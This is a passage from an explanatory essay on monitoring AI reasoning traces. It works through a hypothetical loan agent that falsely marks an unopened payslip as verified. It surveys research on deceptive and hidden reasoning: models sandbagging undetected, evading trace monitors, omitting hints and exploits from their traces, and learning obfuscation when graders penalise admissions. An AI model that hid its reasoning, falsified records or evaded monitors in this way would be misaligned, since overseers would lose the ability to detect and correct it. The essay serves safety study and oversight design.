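The monitor raises 10,089 alarms, and only 90 of them are real, so staff would have to read about 112 flagged traces to find one case of misbehaviour. To make half the alarms real without missing more bad traces, the lender would need to cut false alarms from 9,999 to 90, which requires a true-negative rate of about 0.99991. Staff would then have far fewer traces to read, but the score would rise only from 0.891 to 0.900.

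A second monitor can filter out many of the false alarms. If it has the same two rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently and reads only the flagged traces, it passes on 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. This is one reason to build monitoring in layers, as OpenAI does. But the two monitors together miss 19 bad traces, compared with 10 for the first alone. Assuming independent mistakes is also optimistic, especially if both monitors are versions of the same model.

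How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful if the system can easily ask the agent to try again. The lender could easily rerun a loan assessment, but it could not freeze 10,000 applications while employees looked into them. Guan and colleagues write that false positives have not been a big bottleneck for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a company that can afford to do a lot of reviewing.

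### What OpenAI found in 2025

In almost every setting that Guan and colleagues studied, monitors did much better with the trace alone than with the actions and final answers alone. The exception among the models they compared was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the least monitorable traces but relatively revealing actions. Monitors that could read everything generally did best. All the monitors were OpenAI models, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made OpenAI's own agents look more monitorable than they are, since a monitor may be better at interpreting a related model's behavior.

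Despite their average scores, monitors did very poorly on a test of sycophancy, in which the model judges who is in the wrong in a personal dispute and may lean towards the user's side. In another test, they missed real cases of an agent claiming to have finished a task after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues suggest that a model can tell such a lie without writing out any reasoning. The loan agent's false entry is the same kind of lie, so the lender should expect its monitor to do worse on it than the overall scores suggest.

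Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. The researchers also followed two large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, for the models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the second. It largely rose and fell with the length of the traces, which seems to explain much of this pattern. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but they stressed that two runs are limited evidence.

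A larger model does more computation for each token, so it could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained a series of models, using up to about a hundred times more computing power for the initial training of some than of others. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A company could therefore improve monitorability by running a smaller model for longer, but it would have to pay for more computation and accept slightly weaker performance. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend.

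OpenAI also asked agents about their conduct afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new trace the agent generated before replying, and the improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the reply. If the lender asked its agent to explain a decision, the reply it could forward to the applicant might therefore reveal less than the trace behind it.

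### Astra and the decline of 2026

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. The detailed results in the system card suggest that both reasons for trusting traces have weakened.

Astra needs less written reasoning than Sol to solve problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, estimated that Astra can solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems half the time without any trace, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When Astra is free to write a trace, it also writes less than Sol, and its traces are more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes most of the drop in monitorability to this. Among longer traces,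 the gap in monitorability between the two models mostly closes, but not in every test. For instance, when a patient's opinion sways Astra's diagnosis, the trace tends to give medical reasons that seem independent of that opinion.

Astra's wording can also be a problem for monitors. On the impossible programming tasks, it often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test this was only because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily.

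The largest change is in how much the model can control its traces. Researchers measure this by telling a model to solve a problem while making its trace follow an arbitrary rule, such as avoiding a certain word. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had managed this in only 0.3% of traces 10,000 characters long, which OpenAI found encouraging. By September, the rates for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens were 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Shorter traces are easier to control, so only the three September figures are directly comparable.

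A model with this kind of control is not necessarily hard to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of OpenAI's monitorability tests on 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. OpenAI therefore also tested evasion directly. When it told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the trace caught less than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly all of Sol's. In another test, involving an attack on a decoy system, OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor was reading the trace. Astra then wrote much less, and the trace-only monitor missed attacks that it had always caught before.

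Full-context monitors caught every one of those attacks because the actions themselves were incriminating. Underperformance leaves no such evidence, since a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest one, and OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. However, what Astra can hide appears to be limited. When the hidden task was a mathematics problem hard enough to need written reasoning, a full-context monitor always detected it.

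OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in its other tests. In one comparison, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol. These counts include only the cases the monitor flagged, so if Astra is harder to monitor, missed cases may account for some of the difference.

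It is not clear why Astra changed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, which repeat the same layers so that the model can do more computation between written tokens. OpenAI is fairly confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its traces. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

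GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors with access to both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Customers of GPT-6 Astra get summaries in place of raw reasoning traces, so outsiders have less to check. During UK AISI's tests of the model, these summaries were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated hacking tasks. A lender that relied on summaries could also find them missing.

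Access to the full trace may not solve the problem either. In a UK AISI simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full trace. In 2025, by contrast, monitors that read everything usually did best. The system card gives neither the number of cases nor a cause, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A plausible trace may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged. UK AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It could not easily check this with another company's model, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full traces only with OpenAI's own models.

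## Why a poor explanation can still be a useful warning

A reasoning trace can warn a monitor of misbehaviour even if it misdescribes how the model reached its result. The warning only has to appear much more often when the system misbehaves than when it doesn't, whereas an explanation has to be right about one particular decision. According to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a study by a research organisation that tests AI models, people often conclude that reasoning traces are useless for monitoring because they can misdescribe the model's reasoning. That would follow only if a warning had to meet the same standard as an explanation.

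### The loan trace against four conditions

Barez and colleagues (July 2025, revised November 2026) set four requirements for a faithful account: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Suppose the loan agent's trace has three steps. The first is that half of the applicant's income goes on debt. The second is that the payslip won't open, but the agent will record it as verified anyway. The third is that the score is 44, which is below 50, so the agent will refuse the loan.

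*Causal relevance* means that each step affects the result. Barez and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing a step with its opposite and seeing whether the answer changes. Reversing the first step, so that little of her income goes on debt, should make the agent accept her. Reversing the second, so that the payslip is left unverified, would lower her score by 4 points to 40, and the agent would still refuse her. The payslip step is therefore irrelevant to the refusal, but it probably does matter to the false entry in the database, so how well a trace explains the agent's behavior can depend on which output is being explained.

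This test can mislead because an edited trace may be text that the model would never generate, and the model may react to the strangeness of the text instead of the missing step. Models can also often reach the same answer in several ways. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12".

*Causal dependence* means that the stated steps produced the result. The agent might refuse everyone from the applicant's postcode and give the debt calculation as a false reason. Nobody could tell this by reading the trace. The lender would have to change the postcode, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent still refused.

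*Completeness* requires the trace to include every critical cause, but not every computation. The loan trace leaves out the applicant's short time in her job, which lowered her score by 2 points. This omission is harmless because she would have scored 46 without the penalty and the agent would still have refused her. Omitting a postcode that decided the outcome would make the trace incomplete.

*Soundness*, which Barez and colleagues do not strictly require, means that the reasoning is good. The loan trace is not sound, because an agent cannot verify a document it has not opened. But the overseer is looking for this kind of bad reasoning.

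### How a hint experiment works

Researchers rarely know all the causes of a model's answer, so they add a known one, such as a hint. OpenAI's intervention tests do this to see whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, describes a version that instead checks whether the trace mentions the hint. After the model has answered a question, the researchers choose a different option at random and add the line about a Stanford professor in its favour. They run the model again and keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option. A judge, usually another language model, then looks for the hint in the trace. If it isn't mentioned, the researchers count the trace as unfaithful.

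The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Those models predate reasoning models, but Barez and colleagues cite similar results from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

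### Eleven models and a misleading average

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports the largest set of trials, 9,154 on 11 models in December 2025. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In the 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint 394 times, or 20.7%. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had far fewer trials than the others. When the models were told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, the average was 21.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

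The 20.7% figure covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it is not the share of influenced answers with an honest trace. A model that works out what GDP stands for has little reason to discuss a false tag next to one of the options.

Mehta's breakdown of 5,788 trials allows a better estimate. It combines the two conditions above with a third, in which models were told to report any hints. Models followed the hint in 1,281 trials and failed to mention it in 382 of those (30%). All 382 must come from the first two conditions, because models in the third always mentioned the hint. So when models were not told to report hints, they followed one without mentioning it in 382 of 3,819 trials (10%). The breakdown does not show how often they followed a hint and mentioned it in those 3,819 trials.

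Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they answered yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. He concludes that they had deliberately left it out. This is the weakest part of the study. Asking about hints invites a yes, as Mehta acknowledges, and when he told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they still reported some in 68.2% of trials. He also detected mentions of hints by searching for words such as "notice" and "expert", without having people check the results.

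### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful traces without them. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, so a model that keeps answering no to both cannot be following the reasoning in both traces.

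One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time, the reasoning in its trace was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

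Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

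The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and this could produce contradictions without any hidden preference. But it can't explain every case, because in the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18% of those pairs.

These low rates are compatible with the high rates from hint experiments, which count only answers that a known cause has changed. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and could detect only strong, repeated contradictions. They conclude that a trace is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one. A lender who finds an obvious fault in a trace therefore has reason to check the file, but finding none doesn't justify skipping the check.

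### Is an omission unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose traces omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. But they argue, from three kinds of evidence, that such a trace may be incomplete rather than false.

First, many of the traces that fail the hint test pass other tests. In one of them, the researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did.

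Second, they ran each question 128 times and estimated how likely it was that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of runs that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those whose trace mentions the hint, and C counts the ways of choosing *k* runs. With 16 traces and the professor hint, the probability was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, it hardly rose.

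This helps a monitor less than it seems to, because a monitor usually has only the trace from the run in which the agent misbehaved. If only 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, the formula gives an 84% chance of finding at least one mention among 16 of them, but the chance for a single trace is 10%.

The third kind of evidence is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with a trace from a run with the hint. They compared the result with the model's answer when it had its original trace:

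indirect effect = P(hinted answer, with the trace from the hinted run) − P(hinted answer, with the original trace)

With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three models on every set of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The traces therefore carried some of the hint's influence and did not just justify an answer the model had already reached.

The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the first set of tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results.

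Their reply shows that an omission alone doesn't prove that the rest of a trace is false or had no effect on the answer. But a trace that leaves out the hint that changed the answer still fails as an explanation, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete, because completeness is one of the four conditions. If the lender told the applicant that her debt was the problem when her postcode had decided the outcome, she would contest the wrong reason.

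### What a warning needs

METR tested whether an unfaithful trace can still reveal that a model used a clue to the answer. Its researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave it a clue. If it now got the answer right, it must have used the clue. For comparison, they took problems that the model could sometimes solve and gave it no clue. They then gave a second model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one.

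The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so easy that the model could understand it without writing anything, although in those cases the trace often didn't mention the clue.

METR illustrates this with an invented trace. The clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model makes no progress on the problem, then writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false reason, but anyone reading the trace can see that the answer did not come from solving the problem.

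A monitor needs this kind of difference between good and bad runs. One can express it as a ratio:

P(flag | misconduct) / P(flag | no misconduct)

In METR's experiment the ratio is 0.993 / 0.038, or about 26. If it were 1, you could learn nothing about the model's conduct from a flag, however true the trace was. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that in safety-critical uses, only traces that reliably vary with a model's outputs can give meaningful insight.

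| | Explanation | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| What it must get right | The causes of this decision | Whether misconduct is more likely than usual |
| Flaws that do little harm | Leaving out causes that made no difference | Gaps and invented reasons, if a sign of the misconduct remains |
| Flaw that ruins it | A missing or false decisive cause | Text that looks the same whether or not the system misbehaves |
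| How to test it | Change the stated causes and see whether the decision changes | Count the flags on cases already known to be good or bad |

METR's figures probably overstate how well the monitor works. The researchers had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and they acknowledge that this may have made the models mention the clues more often. The runs with clues also involved harder problems than the runs without, so the detector may have been responding partly to difficulty.

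Barez and colleagues accept that monitoring can work without full faithfulness, as long as the trace contains some information about malicious intent. This is hard to reconcile with their survey of 1,000 papers on reasoning traces. They count 3.1% of the papers as relying on traces for safety purposes, such as human oversight or detecting deception, and say that such claims would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Unfaithful traces would undermine a claim that a system is safe because its reasoning looks sound, but a claim that a monitor catches most attempts at deception depends on its detection rate.

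### Two traces from the loan agent

In the first case, the payslip won't open and the agent writes: "Company policy treats unreadable documents as verified. I will mark this one as verified so that the file passes the check." The lender has no such policy. The agent's statement is worthless as an explanation of the false entry, and a manager who believed it would waste time looking for the policy. The agent may have made the entry because training rewarded it for completing files.

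The trace is a good warning because it shows that the agent could not read the document and intended to record it as verified anyway. The monitor doesn't need to know why. To test whether such traces are reliable, the lender could upload 100 payslips that don't open and 100 that do. Suppose the agent records all 200 as verified, and its traces mention an unreadable file in 90 of the first group and 2 of the second. Such a mention is then 45 times as likely when the file doesn't open (0.90 / 0.02), even if the agent invents a different reason each time for recording the payslip as verified.

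In the second case, the payslip again fails to open and the agent makes the false entry, but the trace reads: "Income 2,000, repayments 1,000. Half of income goes on debt. Score 44, below 50. Refuse." This is a good explanation of the refusal because changing the debt changes the decision and the trace leaves out nothing critical. A letter based on it could meet the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data. But the agent would have written the same words if it had opened the payslip and checked it, so the ratio is 1 and the trace gives no monitor, however capable, any evidence about the false entry.

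A trace may not be enough even when it contains the evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in computer code. When they altered internal activity linked to one model's stated reasoning, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning reflected something real.

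A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It gave exactly the right grade to 42% of this model's analyses, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. Across all three models in the study, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Judging technical work is harder than spotting an admission about a payslip, but some misconduct will be just as technical.

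### When the trace leaves out the dangerous part

The distinction between an explanation and a warning matters less when the misconduct is itself a hidden influence on the decision. If the agent marks down applicants from certain postcodes but its traces mention only debt, the applicant gets a false reason and the monitor sees nothing unusual. Hint experiments imitate this situation, with the hint in place of the postcode, so their results are a strong reason not to rely on traces to detect discrimination. The lender would do better to submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the postcode.

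Evidence is mixed on whether models tend to omit the most dangerous influences. In *Lie to Me* (2026), when a Claude Sonnet model judged the traces, they mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. The rate was 79.4% for unethical hints and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to please the user. A different automated method of judging reversed the order of these two, with rates of 88.4% and 97.3%, so the first result is not reliable enough to be reassuring for monitoring.

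Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with flaws that let a model get a high score by illegitimate means. The models learned to exploit the flaws, but in most cases they almost never mentioned this in their traces. This omission is worse because the models left out the misconduct itself, and a monitor relying on explicit mentions would have missed nearly all of it.

In a reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong objects that following a hint or using a simple exploit takes almost no reasoning. The writer expects harder schemes to require written steps, as do Korbak and colleagues. METR's results support this. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the model to use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out.

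This defence covers only misconduct that a model can't carry out without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra can already do far more without a reasoning trace than its predecessor could. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also points out that a model can do well on every indicator of trace quality and still evade monitors. So the lender would have to measure how often its monitor catches false payslip entries, and measure it again whenever it changed the agent's model.

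## What happens when traces are trained to look acceptable

Monitoring depends on the model continuing to write things that its developer would rather nobody read. For example, in UK AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra's reasoning often recognised the limits of its task before the model went beyond them, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. If customers, courts or regulators treated traces as the official explanation of what a system did, developers would benefit from training models to write traces that look better. The wording might then improve while the conduct stayed the same.

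### Two ways to earn a better score

In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another language model, rewards or penalizes each attempt at a task. Suppose the loan agent's developer trains it on applications with payslips that won't open. The agent earns 1 point for completing a loan file. The developer also wants to get rid of the sentence about recording an unopened payslip as verified, so the agent loses 2 points whenever the grader finds such a sentence in the trace. The developer could instead have the grader check the database entry against the record of the failed attempt to open the payslip, and take away 2 points if the entry is false.

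| What the agent does | Score if the grader penalises the trace | Score if the grader penalises the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the false entry and writes that it is doing so | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Makes the false entry without mentioning it | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Leaves the file incomplete and reports the problem | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty applies to the trace, the agent scores best by making the false entry and not mentioning it there. Penalizing the false entry itself removes any benefit from hiding it, so the agent scores best by being honest.

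*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) provides the first main evidence that real models respond this way. When the reward included a monitor's verdict on the trace, the models kept exploiting flaws in their tasks but stopped writing that they were doing so. Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, draws the lesson that developers damage monitorability when they use a monitor as a source of reward. The damage would also be easy to miss, because a developer who judged progress by the number of flags would see that number fall and might think the cheating had stopped.

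*Transparency & Regulating AI When It Can Deceive*, a policy newsletter, applies the finding to the AI Act and warns that regulators who audit only a system's explanations may be assessing "staged compliance". This goes further than the experiment, which used a penalty in training. A law would have the same effect only if developers responded by rewarding better-looking traces.

### Predicting when training hides the reasoning

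In other experiments, some models learned to disguise their reasoning, while others kept writing legible traces even though training gave them an incentive not to. In 2026, safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict before training starts which outcome to expect.

The reward can be divided into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. The output reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a good result, while the trace reward shapes only the words. The two rewards conflict when the words that score well cannot also describe the computation that scores well.

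The two rewards are *in conflict* if no text can satisfy both. The loan agent's rewards conflict because it earns one point for making a false entry and loses two for describing it. The rewards are *orthogonal* if some text satisfies both. For example, a reward for writing traces entirely in capital letters would be harmless, since the agent could still say that it planned to falsify a record. The rewards are *aligned* if writing a high-scoring trace also improves the model's work. Rewarding each correct step of the debt calculation would probably do this, because correct steps lead to a correct score.

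The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a model put a backdoor, or hidden security hole, into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to work out the final state of a coin after several flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They combined each task with different trace rewards, using both full reinforcement learning and a version that works through the model's prompt. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, for instance, a penalty for long traces led the model to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking.

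Training was also much harder when the rewards conflicted. Models start with a strong tendency to write down what they are doing, and overcoming that tendency takes a lot of pressure. Some earlier experiments may have found no hidden reasoning because the pressure was too weak or too brief.

The framework helps show which legal standards would be dangerous if a developer rewarded traces for meeting them. Plain language seems harmless, since an agent can admit to a false entry in plain words. Conciseness, which the GDPR requires of an explanation, is riskier because it resembles the length penalty in the coin task. The worst standard would be that a trace may contain only acceptable reasons. If marking down applicants from certain postcodes improved the agent's score for predicting defaults, it could satisfy both rewards only by leaving the postcode out of the trace.

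The researchers assume that traces start out transparent, and they mainly consider tasks in which the model does its essential work in the trace. The false payslip entry isn't such a task, so a little training might remove the sentence about it.

### Accidental training on traces

Developers have also trained on traces by mistake. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders could read the traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It discovered this after building a system that automatically detects such training and running it on past training runs. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's report in draft, adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Graders could read the traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models, Mythos,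 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect. Its graders gave similar scores with and without the traces, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is about rare admissions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model wrote that it wanted power for itself, and the grader marked it down. That would be about 15 attempts in a million (the review miscalculates this as 150), too few to show up in OpenAI's comparison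 of grader scores. The model might still learn from them never to mention the goal, and its overall monitorability score might not change.

Outsiders cannot judge whether 15 in a million is too few to matter, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. That scale may be so large that even this tiny fraction exceeds the amount of training in almost any published study of how quickly traces deteriorate. OpenAI responded with its own experiments. All but one put more samples under pressure than the mistake had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood accepts this result for properties such as how confident a trace sounds, but rare admissions might change at a different rate under training.

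Redwood puts the chance that the mistake suppressed admissions of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects a monitor would usually still catch the model planning something harmful. The main loss would be evidence of the model's inclinations, and later models trained on its output could inherit the problem. Redwood also says OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

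### Pressure that comes through the answer

Training can change a model's traces even if the grader never reads them. The same model generates the trace and the answer, so habits it learns for one can spread to the other. If the lender's developer rewarded polite letters that admitted no fault, the agent might start to write its traces in the same style. Redwood Research calls this spillover and thinks it may well affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental training did. It thinks the same may be true of training new models on text from older ones, which can pass on traces that were already hard to monitor.

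OpenAI's view of this indirect pressure has become less optimistic. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over their traces as reassuring. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase this control. It also found that models that predict text better before any such training can reason more without a trace. OpenAI calls control over traces and the ability to reason without them imperfect proxies for monitorability, but takes them together as a sign that smarter models will be harder to monitor.

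Rewarding answers doesn't always harm monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes better monitorability as an unplanned by-product of rewarding answers that a program can check. This fits the early rise in monitorability that Guan and colleagues saw in two of OpenAI's training runs. The indirect risk from rewarding answers is therefore real but uncertain in size, whereas directly penalizing a model for admitting misconduct is known to have a bad effect.

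### Keeping graders away from the trace

The simplest countermeasure is to hide the trace from whatever assigns the reward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under the accompanying guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, which are the equivalent of the false entry in the loan example.

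The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not what happens after deployment. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. This would stop someone from deleting the payslip sentence afterwards, but it can't restore a sentence that training has taught the agent not to write. Hiding traces from graders doesn't prevent spillover either, so a developer also has to keep measuring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

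The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, had recommended something similar in January. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers not train traces to "look nice", all else being equal. It also recommends that they publish monitorability tests and consider giving up a small gain in capability if it would make traces much less legible.

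The Forum declines to recommend publishing traces because developers might then feel pressure to "sanitize" them for the public. The mechanism is the same as in the legal case, except that the reader is the public. The brief does allow for exceptions, such as process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps. This requires training on the trace, but it might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. The DeepMind framework suggests that this loss need not occur if the rewards are aligned.

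Another solution is to have a separate model summarize the trace, because a developer can train that model to write clearly and politely without changing the agent. The lender could show the applicant the summary and leave the raw trace to the monitor. But this works only if the developer never uses readers' reactions to the summary to reward the agent. If the developer trained the loan agent on customers' ratings of the summaries, an agent that wrote about falsifying a record would sometimes get an alarming summary and a low rating. Training would then discourage the agent from writing about falsification, even though no customer had read the trace.

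### The case for showing raw traces

Hiding raw traces protects them from one kind of pressure but leaves the lender dependent on a company it can't check. *The Encrypted Reasoning Problem* (2026), a newsletter issue on AI documentation, suggests that if OpenAI needs to read a model's reasoning for safety, the businesses that use the model need to read it for compliance. It argues that nobody can govern what they can't document. It treats summaries as only a partial remedy and favors DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose full traces users can read.

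In the newsletter's own reading, hidden traces also make it impossible to comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. But a lender can interpret a credit score if it knows what the score measures and how reliable it is, which may not require the trace. The EU has also postponed Article 13 until December 2027 for systems like the lender's.

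Reading the trace wouldn't let the lender verify the agent's logic either, contrary to what the newsletter assumes, because DeepSeek-R1's traces left out most of the hints in Chen and colleagues' tests. The objection to hiding traces is stronger for misconduct, because a lender that rents a hosted model can't see the sentence about the payslip. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that the sentence will stay in the trace. OpenAI's accidental training affected models whose raw traces customers couldn't read, and outsiders learned of it only because the company told them. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The newsletter reports that OpenAI has cited both its competitive advantage and safety monitoring, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

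Reading a trace damages it only if readers' reactions feed back into training, so a developer could give some readers access and keep their opinions out of the reward. For example, it could run the lender's monitoring instructions on the raw traces and send the lender only the flags. The lender would learn that the agent had recorded a payslip as verified without opening it, and the developer would not have to publish anything.

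Independent assessors could check the developer's work. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The newsletter welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers evaluators' access.

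### Whether the law creates this pressure

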